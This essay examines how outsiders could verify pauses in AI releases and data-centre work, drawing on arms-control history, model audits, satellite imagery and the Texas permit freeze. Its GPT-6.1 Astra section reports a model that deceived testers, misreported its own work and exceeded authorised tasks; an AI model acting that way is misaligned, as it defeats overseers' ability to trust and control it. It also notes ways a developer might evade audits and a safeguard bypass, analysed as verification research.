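The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but allows them to keep such agents for medicine, defence and other peaceful purposes. Whether a vat of anthrax breaks the treaty therefore depends on how much there is and what it is for.

The treaty provides for no routine inspections. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that negotiators deliberately left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site checks. The United States had already given up its own germ weapons, thought them of little military use, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

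The Soviet Union cheated for nearly two decades. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants. They worked under cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical complex called Biopreparat. Estimates of the workforce run as high as 65,000. Satellite images don't show fermenters, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine looks the same as one that grows them for a warhead.

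Outsiders did once see evidence of the programme. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. But the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and gave further details. British and American experts visited four of the institutes in January 1991 and saw equipment that seemed far too large for vaccine research, but their hosts insisted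 that the work was defensive.

Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme, but it took 14 years from the treaty's entry into force for a senior insider to reach the West. Even the defectors had only partial knowledge, because Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the military's highest-level decisions. Employees of an AI company in a democracy can speak out far more easily than Soviet scientists could, but a state AI project with security clearances would be closer to the Soviet case.

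### The treaty that nobody has negotiated

By 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France had declared that they no longer made plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons. China has made no such declaration, though most outside analysts think it stopped around 1990. India, Pakistan and North Korea have continued production. The declared halts are national moratoria, like the current ones on nuclear tests, but no worldwide network checks that countries keep to them.

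From a distance, an outsider could have learned little about whether Russia had stopped producing plutonium for weapons. Three of its plutonium reactors also supplied heat and electricity to nearby towns, so they kept running after 1994, and the last one closed in 2010. Until then they kept making weapons-grade plutonium, which Russia promised not to put into weapons. Detecting a running reactor therefore didn't show that Russia had broken its promise. Outsiders could confirm where the plutonium went only through an agreement that let American monitors check the stored material.

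In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a verifiable treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons everywhere. The task went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member has a veto. A negotiating committee met for a few weeks in 1998 and achieved nothing. Members then tied the talks to other disputes, including one over weapons in space. They agreed on a programme of work in 2009, but Pakistan blocked its implementation. Pakistan objected mainly that a ban on only new production would leave India with the larger stock. A 2008 exemption from nuclear trade rules also lets India import uranium for its power stations and save its own for bombs. Pakistan wants the treaty to cover existing stocks, which most of the established nuclear powers refuse.

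Verification caused a separate argument. In 2004 the United States announced that it still wanted a treaty but thought effective verification unachievable. Inspections thorough enough to be useful would, it said, expose secrets central to national security and still leave doubts. The Obama administration reversed this position in 2009. Proposals for checking the ban vary in ambition, but the main tasks are:

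- making sure that closed enrichment and reprocessing plants stay closed, for which seals, cameras and occasional visits would mostly do;
- measuring what goes in and out of plants that still run for civilian purposes;
- following newly made material to confirm that none of it reaches a weapon, even when it becomes fuel for nuclear submarines, whose design navies keep secret;
- searching for plants that nobody has declared.

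Measurement alone could miss enough plutonium for several bombs. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If inspectors can measure the flow to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and checks on the plant's design. Old weapons plants are even harder to check because their walls already carry traces of weapons-grade uranium. Such traces would be a strong sign of cheating at a new civilian plant, but at an old weapons plant they may be decades old.

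### Vaynman and Volpe's explanation

Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology determine how hard it is to control by treaty. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones from how the equipment looks, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. When the two uses look alike, other states need closer monitoring to detect cheating. The second, integration, is how widely armies and industry use the technology. When it is widely used, inspectors might learn more about matters outside the agreement, so states are less willing to let them in.

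| | Few uses | Spread through the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | States rely on their own intelligence or limited inspections (warships) |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | States need close inspections and can tolerate them (nuclear material) | "Dead zone": states need close inspections and refuse them (cyber weapons, satellites since 1970) |

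They tested this on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 episodes. They graded 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same two people built the categories and graded the cases, and only five episodes fall in the dead zone. The two also say that the theory isolates the effect of technology and leaves out politics, the balance of power and much else.

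North Korea could let inspectors into Yongbyon because they would learn about plutonium but very little about the rest of the army, which fits the theory's account of why an agreement was possible. The theory does less to explain why the agreement failed to catch the enrichment. A secret centrifuge plant is hard to find, but once it is found, its secrecy is evidence that it is not civilian. In discussing the stronger inspection rules that the IAEA introduced in 1997, Vaynman and Volpe note that as cheats turned to hiding their plants, military work became easier to tell from peaceful work but harder to detect.

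The biological treaty is their moderate case, because the theory predicts that states would hardly ever agree on one. They answer that the treaty had no means of verification and failed to restrain the Soviet Union. The timing is also a problem for the theory, because by their own account commercial uses of biotechnology multiplied after scientists learned to modify genes in 1973, a year after governments had signed the treaty. Industrial secrets therefore explain the later failures to add inspections, most recently at the start of the 2000s, better than they explain the original omission. Soviet secrecy and American complacency were probably enough to cause that omission.

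In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, Daley (2026) also objects to attributing too much to the technology. He points out that the later talks on biological inspections failed partly because of ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls and defensive research. He still thinks the theory helps explain why the politics was so difficult. The chemical industry's history supports his caution, because the industry reaches into as many parts of the economy as biotechnology does, yet it accepted intrusive inspections in the 1990s. Vaynman and Volpe think it did so because it was older, had fewer secrets left to protect, and was already used to government inspectors.

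They do not discuss the proposed ban on producing fissile material, but their framework groups it with other nuclear agreements, where inspections should be tolerable. This is true of countries without nuclear weapons, which have accepted inspections of their civilian plants for decades. Inspections are riskier for a nuclear power, because inspectors at its military plants might learn about its warheads or submarines. The American position in 2004 rested partly on that fear. But Pakistan used its veto because of how much material India already had, and better inspections would not change that.

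Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian programs will look alike and both will be everywhere. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI, since the effects are observable, and accept that they will learn of violations only after the damage is done. Daley places the computers that train AI somewhere between missiles and biotechnology, because outsiders can see the data centre, but the same chips may serve a commercial product one day and an intelligence agency the next. The two views are compatible, since Vaynman and Volpe are discussing software and Daley is discussing the machines it runs on.

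### What made production hard to confirm

Production, unlike a test, continues for years. Outsiders who find a hidden plant still don't know how much it has made. If it makes enough uranium for one bomb a year and they find it after eight years, its owner has enough for eight bombs, and closing the plant doesn't remove that uranium. A plant too small to matter much over a month can matter a great deal over a decade, so outsiders have to keep checking for as long as the ban lasts.

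Weapons production can be hard to find because its emissions are low, or hard to recognize because the site looks civilian. A centrifuge hall uses so little power that outsiders may never find it. Outsiders could photograph a Soviet vaccine institute but could not tell from its appearance what it was making. Better satellites might help a little with finding hidden sites, but they would do almost nothing to show what a known site makes. To learn that, somebody has to go inside or talk to a person who works there.

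Existing stocks would weaken even a perfectly verified halt in production. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, has estimated Russia's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 680 tonnes, give or take 120. At 25 kg a bomb, 120 tonnes is enough for 4,800 weapons, which would take a secret plant making one bomb's worth a year 4,800 years to produce. A halt still limits how far a stock can grow, which matters most for countries that have little. For a country with a large stock, it could take decades for a halt to affect what its forces can do.

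## Can outsiders see that new models are no longer being released?

The public release of a model is the AI activity most like a weapons test, because outsiders can see it happen. A company that sells a new model has to tell customers that it exists, and they can try it within minutes. If a company promised to release no new models and then released one, the breach would be public the same day.

### Lists, weights and test prompts

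Model lists are the easiest thing to check. OpenAI keeps a dated page of its releases, including GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Developers usually publish documentation too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety testing of its latest models, came out on 17 November, the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra. A company could leave a model off these pages, but customers would find out if it sold the model widely.

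Outsiders also keep their own lists of models. The research organisation Epoch AI gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. By mid-2026 the index covered 168 models. Epoch also records how the public can access each one, such as through a programming interface or by downloading the weights.

Published weights are the most lasting evidence of a release. The Chinese company Z.ai put the weights of its GLM-5.2 model online on 16 June, and anyone could download and examine them. Z.ai cannot recall or alter the copies other people have saved.

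A developer might try to evade a release pause by releasing a new model under an old name. Outsiders can look for this by sending the same prompts before and during the pause and comparing the answers. Models choose their words partly at random, so one changed answer doesn't prove that the model is new, and testers have to compare large samples. The method in *You've Changed* (2025) detects unannounced updates from fairly generic text. *KBF* (2026) instead uses factual questions to identify a model by the limits of its knowledge.

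The comparison is easier when the weights are public, because testers can run their own copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one method. For each prompt, the tester ranks the online service's answer among many answers from the tester's copy. If both are running the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so a lopsided set of ranks reveals a difference. With a closed model, testers can only compare new answers with old ones, so they have to start collecting answers before the pause begins.

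A changed result shows only that the service did not match the reference under the conditions of the test, as *KBF* cautions. The developer might have compressed the old model to save money or changed its safety filters, rather than released a new model. A cheating developer could hide a new model by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the old one, or by randomly mixing answers from the two, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns. But a company gains little from a new model that it can't advertise, so silent replacement is probably not the main way to evade a release pause.

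### Selected customers and the company's own staff

A developer can profit from a new model without releasing it widely, by giving it to a few chosen customers. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to ordinary subscribers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Another company could keep a model limited to such a group for a year. The terms of a release pause would therefore have to specify how many outside users count as a release.

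Outsiders can sometimes see the effects of a model whose use is restricted. In April, Anthropic announced that partners in its Project Glasswing had already been using an early version of its Mythos model to find and fix software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. AI probably contributed to this rise, but the peak came two months after Anthropic's announcement, and the count doesn't show which model found the flaws.

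A company's internal use of its models is the hardest for outsiders to see. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi cites the system card as showing that OpenAI had been using both GPT-6.2 models internally. Outsiders could learn this only after OpenAI released the models and published the card. If it had never released them, it might never have published a card.

### How long a silence has to last

Outsiders can see on any given day that no new model has come out, but they cannot tell at first whether developers have stopped releasing models or are between releases. Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of the usual wait. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the top score between February 2024 and June 2026, the first on 29 February 2024 and the last on 23 April 2026. That makes 16 gaps in 784 days, or one new record every seven weeks on average.

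Suppose that records arrive at random at this steady rate, and that each is independent of the last. The chance of seeing none for t weeks is then:

P(no record in t weeks) = e^(−t/7)

| Weeks without a record | Chance of this if releases continue as before |
|---|---|
| 6 | 42% |
| 7 | 37% |
| 14 | 14% |
| 21 | 5% |
| 32 | 1% |

Six weeks without a new model, the minimum length of Anthropic's current training delay, would be almost no evidence that anything had changed. If developers were still releasing models as usual, a 21-week silence would have about a 5% chance of occurring. The probability that releases are continuing also depends on how likely observers thought a change was beforehand. Observers who started with even odds, and who were sure that a real pause would produce silence, would be about 95% confident after 21 weeks that something had changed. The cause could be a pause,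 but it could also be technical trouble or a shortage of chips.

The formula's assumptions are only roughly true. The median gap between records was about seven weeks, and the longest was 14 weeks. If the gaps were random, half would be shorter than about five weeks, and two of the 16 would probably exceed 14 weeks. Records have therefore come more evenly than they would at random, and a 21-week gap may be less than 5% likely. But the rate can change. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023, and at that pace a 21-week gap would be normal. Releases also aren't independent, since companies watch their rivals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026.

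Epoch counts any increase in the score as a record, even one within the margin of error. If it counted only clear increases, records would usually be further apart, and outsiders would have to go longer without seeing one before concluding that releases had stopped. A major model can also come out without setting a record. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, did not set one because it scored 161.00, against 161.29 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

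A gap in one company's records is much weaker evidence of a pause than a gap across all companies. A company that sets a quarter of the records sets one about every 28 weeks, and even without a pause it would go 21 weeks without one 47% of the time. Outsiders would have to wait 84 weeks for that chance to fall to 5%. They could shorten the wait by counting all of a company's products. OpenAI's page lists five entries between 22 September and 4 November, about one every 11 days, so at that rate five weeks without any would be unusual. But one of the five is an image generator, and a company could probably keep releasing those during a pause on frontier models.

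### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Withdrawing a model that people already use is much easier to confirm than not releasing the next one. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 18 days offline.

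Any customer could confirm both the suspension and the return by sending a request. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reported the return. During the suspension, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) wrongly reported that Fable 5 had come back around 18 June. It withdrew the claim because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June. That page is the company's own statement, but a customer with an account could have checked for themselves in a minute.

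Outsiders had to trust Anthropic and the government about the rest. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company statement quoted in Willison (2026), but did not bar its American staff. Customers could not see whether the foreign employees had stopped using the models. The public also could not follow access to Mythos 5, which the government approved for a set of US organisations on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline.

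When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had also added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and warned that it would block more harmless coding work than before. Blocked requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Someone who sent the same prompts in June and July could therefore have received different answers even if Fable 5 itself hadn't changed, and couldn't have proved from the answers whether it had.

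The suspension took effect the day the order arrived, and Anthropic lifted it within a day of the order's end. Outsiders have to keep checking to confirm such a suspension, but this takes almost no effort. No government could suspend GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published during those 18 days, in the same way, because its users can run it on their own machines.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks testers had authorised.

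Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. They could also see that OpenAI was still releasing models, since it launched GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the announcement and advertised "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. They had to take OpenAI's word for the October date, the test results and the reason. The account is believable, because a company has little to gain from falsely saying that its product deceives people. But outsiders would have seen the same thing if OpenAI had dropped the model because it was too expensive to run, and they could not tell whether staff went on using it.

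The gap ended on 17 November, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after its September announcement (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Customers had waited 75 days since GPT-6 Astra, less than the 98 days that OpenAI's o1 spent at the top of Epoch's index. If OpenAI had said nothing in September, customers would have had no reason to think it was holding anything back.

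Outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-6.2 Astra is the shelved GPT-6.1 with more training. They also can't check how far OpenAI has fixed the faults, because only OpenAI can compare the two versions. The system card, as quoted by thezvi, says the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had given GPT-6.1's misleading reports about its own work as one reason for shelving it.

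### What a release pause would achieve

A pause in releases would keep new abilities away from most people who might misuse them, such as criminals looking for software flaws. It would also give everyone else time to prepare. Outsiders could confirm most of what produces these benefits.

A pause in releases would slow AI development much less than a halt in bomb testing slowed weapons development. Weapons designers exploded bombs partly to learn whether a design worked, so a halt in testing held them back. An AI company can learn most of what it needs to know about a new model by running it on its own computers, and it can also use the model to help develop the next one. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A release pause would have kept the model from the public but left it with the engineers best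 able to use it to build a successor.

One could argue that stopping releases would also slow development, because developers would eventually run short of money and outside feedback. Investors supply the enormous sums that training takes because they expect sales, and customers find faults that a company's own testers miss.

But existing models would still bring in revenue, and if every developer paused, none would lose customers to a rival's newer model. Chips that would have served the new model's customers could be used for research instead. Staff and a few trusted partners can supply much of the feedback. Investors also seem willing to wait a while. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after scrapping one model and postponing its stock-market listing until next year. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI was launching a replacement model by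 then. A release pause of a few months would probably slow development very little. One that lasted years could leave a company that depends on sales and new investment short of money, though it wouldn't affect a government-funded project.

A long release pause would also leave outsiders knowing less about what AI can do, since benchmark results and system cards mostly arrive with new models. The first release afterwards would give them only late and imprecise evidence of the progress made during the pause. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, six months of hidden progress would appear as a jump of about 7 points, which is smaller than the 12-point margin of error Epoch gives for GPT-5.5 Pro (158 to 170).

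## Can outsiders see that a data centre is no longer being built or run?

A pause on building or running data centres would affect a developer's computers, which a pause on releases leaves running. The largest data centres are easy to notice. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers 96 of the largest, which together have enough capacity for 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of computing equipment. Including cooling and other overheads, they could draw 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

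When construction halts, the ground stops changing, the machinery leaves and no new equipment arrives. A finished site's buildings look the same after it shuts down, but the site stops drawing power and giving off heat.

### How analysts find and measure a site

Analysts usually begin with a document. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, staff read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county for newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

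From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse, with a large, flat, pale roof. Analysts tell the two apart by the equipment around the building:

- Cooling units are boxes or towers with fans on top, next to the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, are rows of plain rectangles without fans.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open grey lot with transformers and cables, but in China it is often inside a building of its own.

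The cooling units also reveal the site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The analyst counts the units and their fans, measures the fans, and estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of similar products. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

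IT power is the most power that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Using the model, they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by a standard industry conversion.

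Air-quality permits can also help outsiders estimate a data centre's peak power demand. Operators normally need one because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and it states how many generators they will install and how powerful they are. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest new sites.

Grid filings show what developers have asked for, which may be far more than anyone will build. By August, companies had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to connect projects totalling more than 474 GW, over five times the state's record demand. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September ERCOT provisionally placed only 66.4 GW of projects in its top tier.

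Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where it had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data. Mistaking the type of cooler causes much larger errors. When the analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model's estimate was 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside.

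The estimate for Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the second-largest site on the list, relies heavily on figures from its owner, SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a company filing describes groups of processors that draw about 210, 220 and at least 400 MW, or 830 MW in all. Adding Epoch AI's usual 14% for other computing equipment gives the published estimate of 946 MW. The analysts could see enough cooling equipment to support about 850 MW and enough power equipment for about 900 MW, so the company's figure is plausible.

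Analysts rarely see the chips. Epoch AI usually infers their type from what the owner was buying a few months before the site opened, and works out their number from the site's IT power. By this method, Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100 chips.

### Announcements and images compared

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how far outsiders can rely on what companies announce. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, studied two sites using ordinary daylight images. The first was a 100 MW data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The study uses eight images of it, taken between May 2024 and November 2025. They came from Google Earth and from Sentinel-2, a group of European satellites whose images are free but have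 pixels 10 metres across.

| Khazna's announcement | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| October 2024: construction has begun | Disturbed ground and a marked-out perimeter the day before |
| October 2024: the site will be operating by the third quarter of 2025 | Part of the main building was still bare foundation in August 2025 |
| April 2025: the steel structures are complete | Foundations were unfinished 18 days earlier, and the steel was only nearing completion in August |
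| April 2025: the first phase will be finished in December 2026 | Steady progress, with much of the roof on by November 2025 |

The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the company's original opening date was clearly too optimistic. A company that falsely claimed to have paused would want to hide progress instead of exaggerating it. The same images would also reveal that progress, as long as the work was outdoors.

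At the second site, the original Colossus, also in Memphis, outsiders caught the owner exceeding a limit. According to the study, the company had permits for 15 gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite image from October showed 12. This limit was easy to check because turbines stand outdoors, where analysts can count them.

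The author also used an image to estimate the capacity of a new substation at Colossus. It was roughly the same size as a substation whose capacity the local utility had published, so the author estimated about 150 MW. The utility's figures later agreed with this estimate.

The study quotes Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellites reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. Epoch AI's results partly undercut their argument about power capacity, but Heim and Pilz are still right about the chips and about how much of the capacity is in use at any moment.

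### How soon a construction halt becomes clear

Satellites have recorded at least one halt in construction. Epoch AI's images show that work on the second phase of Fairwater, in Wisconsin, paused in January 2025.

How quickly outsiders notice depends first on how often they get a clear picture. Sentinel-2 passes over most places about every five days, but cloud spoils many of the images. Its images show cleared land and new roofs but are too coarse to show cranes or chillers. To see those, analysts need pixels of 50 centimetres or less. A recent image at that resolution costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. At $300 to $3,000 each, monthly images of all 96 sites would cost roughly $350,000 to $3.5 million a year, which a government could easily afford but a volunteer group probably could not.

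In practice, analysts publish less often. The dated entries for Colossus 2 between September 2025 and June 2026 are six to twelve weeks apart. The Ajman study includes no image between mid-November 2024 and early April 2025, so it could have missed a three-month halt in that period.

Outsiders must then rule out the possibility that work is continuing but had a slow month. Suppose, for illustration, that a site in early construction changes visibly in 80% of months. If work continues and the months are independent, the chance of seeing no change is 20% for one month, 4% for two and under 1% for three. Once the roof is on, most of the work moves indoors. If the site then changes visibly in only 40% of months, the chance takes six months to fall below 5%. In practice the months are not independent, because delays tend to last, and a dispute or a late delivery can hold up a site for a whole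 season. So a halt at a single site might take two or three months to confirm early in construction and half a year or more later on.

Once a site's roof is finished, outsiders can tell sooner whether construction has stopped by tracking equipment deliveries. At Colossus 2, analysts counted 121 chillers in September 2025, and by January a large array of fans had appeared beside the building. If the number of cooling units stays the same from one image to the next, the site is probably not gaining much capacity, even if electrical work continues inside.

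Outsiders would recognise a general halt sooner than a halt at one site. If ten sites in early construction all showed no change for a month, separate local delays would be a very unlikely explanation. Another shared cause, such as a shortage of electrical transformers, would still be possible.

### The Texas pause

A government can also stop giving permission to build or connect data centres. Outsiders can confirm this from public notices, but construction may carry on.

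On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the state's grid. Cobler (2026) reported the order that day in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, a headline that overstated what ERCOT then did. ERCOT (2026) paused its study of new connections and stopped giving large data centres and cryptocurrency mines final approval to draw power. The pause held up 17 sites that had passed every other step, with an eventual combined peak demand of 6,608 MW. It did not apply to sites below 75 MW. In April, ERCOT had counted 157 planned sites of between 25 and 75 MW, with a combined demand of 8,766 MW.

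The order also did not affect data centres that were already operating, as Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes. One of them was the Stargate campus in Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Oracle told investors on 10 September that six of the campus's eight buildings had been delivered, according to Kern (2026), *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*. Epoch AI puts those six at 618 MW. It estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, which Oracle has not confirmed, and now lists the campus at 824 MW. If that is right, the campus, one of the world's largest AI sites, grew by a third during the Texas pause.

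Abbott added a second pause on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*). Some permits still went through, and two campaign groups spotted them in October, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The regulator then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system. The campaigners could catch the breach because the permits were public.

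The permit pause ended on 16 November, and the regulator has since approved a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause still appears to be in force. The National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT is due to file its audit reports on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. Abbott has lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised her own moratorium after she takes office in January.

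Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* wrongly treats the return of environmental permits as the end of the whole freeze, even though everything was on public record. The 1,800 projects were requests in ERCOT's queue, and most of them still could not connect to the grid. Developers can also avoid the queue by building sites with no grid connection, which generally fall outside ERCOT's process, according to the American Public Power Association.

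### What a construction pause leaves running

If all construction stopped, existing data centres could still train very large models. A single H100 would need about 800 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Colossus 2, which has the capacity of 1.1 million H100s, could finish it in a little over six hours if all its chips could work on one job as efficiently as the single H100. They probably couldn't, but even at a quarter of that efficiency the run would take about a day, and one ten times larger would take about eleven days.

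An owner can also raise a site's computing capacity by installing newer chips, without changing anything outside. Epoch AI puts the original Colossus at 276,000 H100-equivalents on 340 MW, or about 810 per megawatt. Colossus 2, which has newer chips, gets about 1,180 per megawatt. If the older site could match that on the same power supply, its capacity would rise by 45%, to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. The owner might have to change the pipes and cabling indoors, but satellite images could look the same.

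Outsiders would be more likely to notice if a company converted an existing building. Cleanview, which tracks data centres, lists one of the same owner's sites, in Mississippi, as a former warehouse. Analysts watching for land clearing or a new roof would miss a conversion like this, because it needs neither. But the owner still has to install cooling equipment and a power supply, usually outdoors.

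### Heat and power

A pause would have to cover operation as well as construction to stop existing data centres from working. Methods that measure a site's capacity are little help in confirming that it has stopped running, because a chiller looks the same from above whether it is on or off. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, analysts cannot tell how fast the fans are turning. Cars outside a finished data centre show little more than that staff are there.

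Thermal cameras detect the heat itself. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, takes images with pixels as small as 3.5 metres across, which should be fine enough to separate a row of chillers from the roof beside it. One of the large fans in Omaha would cover about two pixels. Landsat's free thermal images have pixels about 100 metres across, so a whole data hall may fill only a handful. According to the study, HotSat-2 should show useful detail, but this still needs to be tested. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to help determine when a site started running. This is some evidence that the heat is recognisable, although drones fly much closer than satellites.

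Analysts can't read a site's power use directly from a thermal image, which records surface temperature. Sunshine heats roofs, so night images are better, and clouds block the view. Cooling towers carry off much of their heat as water vapour, so they may look cooler than chillers doing the same work. A site that normally gives off hundreds of megawatts of heat should still look very different when it is off. A partial shutdown would be harder to recognise because data centres normally run below capacity. Epoch AI reports that they typically use only 60–80% of it on average, owing to idle time and maintenance.

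Electricity suppliers meter large customers continuously and could confirm a shutdown within the hour, but they usually treat a customer's consumption as confidential and publish only regional totals. If the Abilene campus switched off, demand in Texas would fall by about 1% of its record peak, which outsiders could easily mistake for the effect of a change in the weather. The Memphis utility has told the public how much power it makes available to the original Colossus, but that doesn't show how much the site uses from day to day.

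ERCOT's audit also gives it information that outsiders lack. It can ask developers for purchase orders and contracts, and inspect some sites due to connect soon. The names of those that did not respond will appear in the confidential version of its report on data centres' effects on local communities, but not in the public one. A proposed standard contract would require large customers in Texas to disclose their energy use and submit to audits, according to The National Law Review. But disclosure to a grid operator would help a foreign government only if the operator shared the figures.

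A grid meter also doesn't measure power that a site generates for itself. Colossus 2 gets much of its electricity from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Outsiders would have to watch those turbines too, but a thermal camera should detect the hot exhaust they give off when running.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests that operators could fit tamper-detecting power meters to existing machines. The meters could confirm that the chips were off, but couldn't show whether running chips were being used for training or inference.

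Even a clear shutdown may be weak evidence about what a particular company is doing, because developers often share or rent sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, so a pause by Anthropic alone would not shut it down. Anthropic agreed in May to use all of the original Colossus. A shutdown there would be much better evidence that Anthropic had stopped work at that site, but the company could still be using computers elsewhere.

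### How quickly the work could resume

A builder who has kept the contractors and the permits could probably have crews back on a paused site within weeks. New capacity would take longer, depending on how far the work had got. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over one year and 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. The fastest builders need much less time. The original Colossus took 122 days to build, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). At Colossus 2, the first cluster was running less than eight months after land clearing began next to an existing building.

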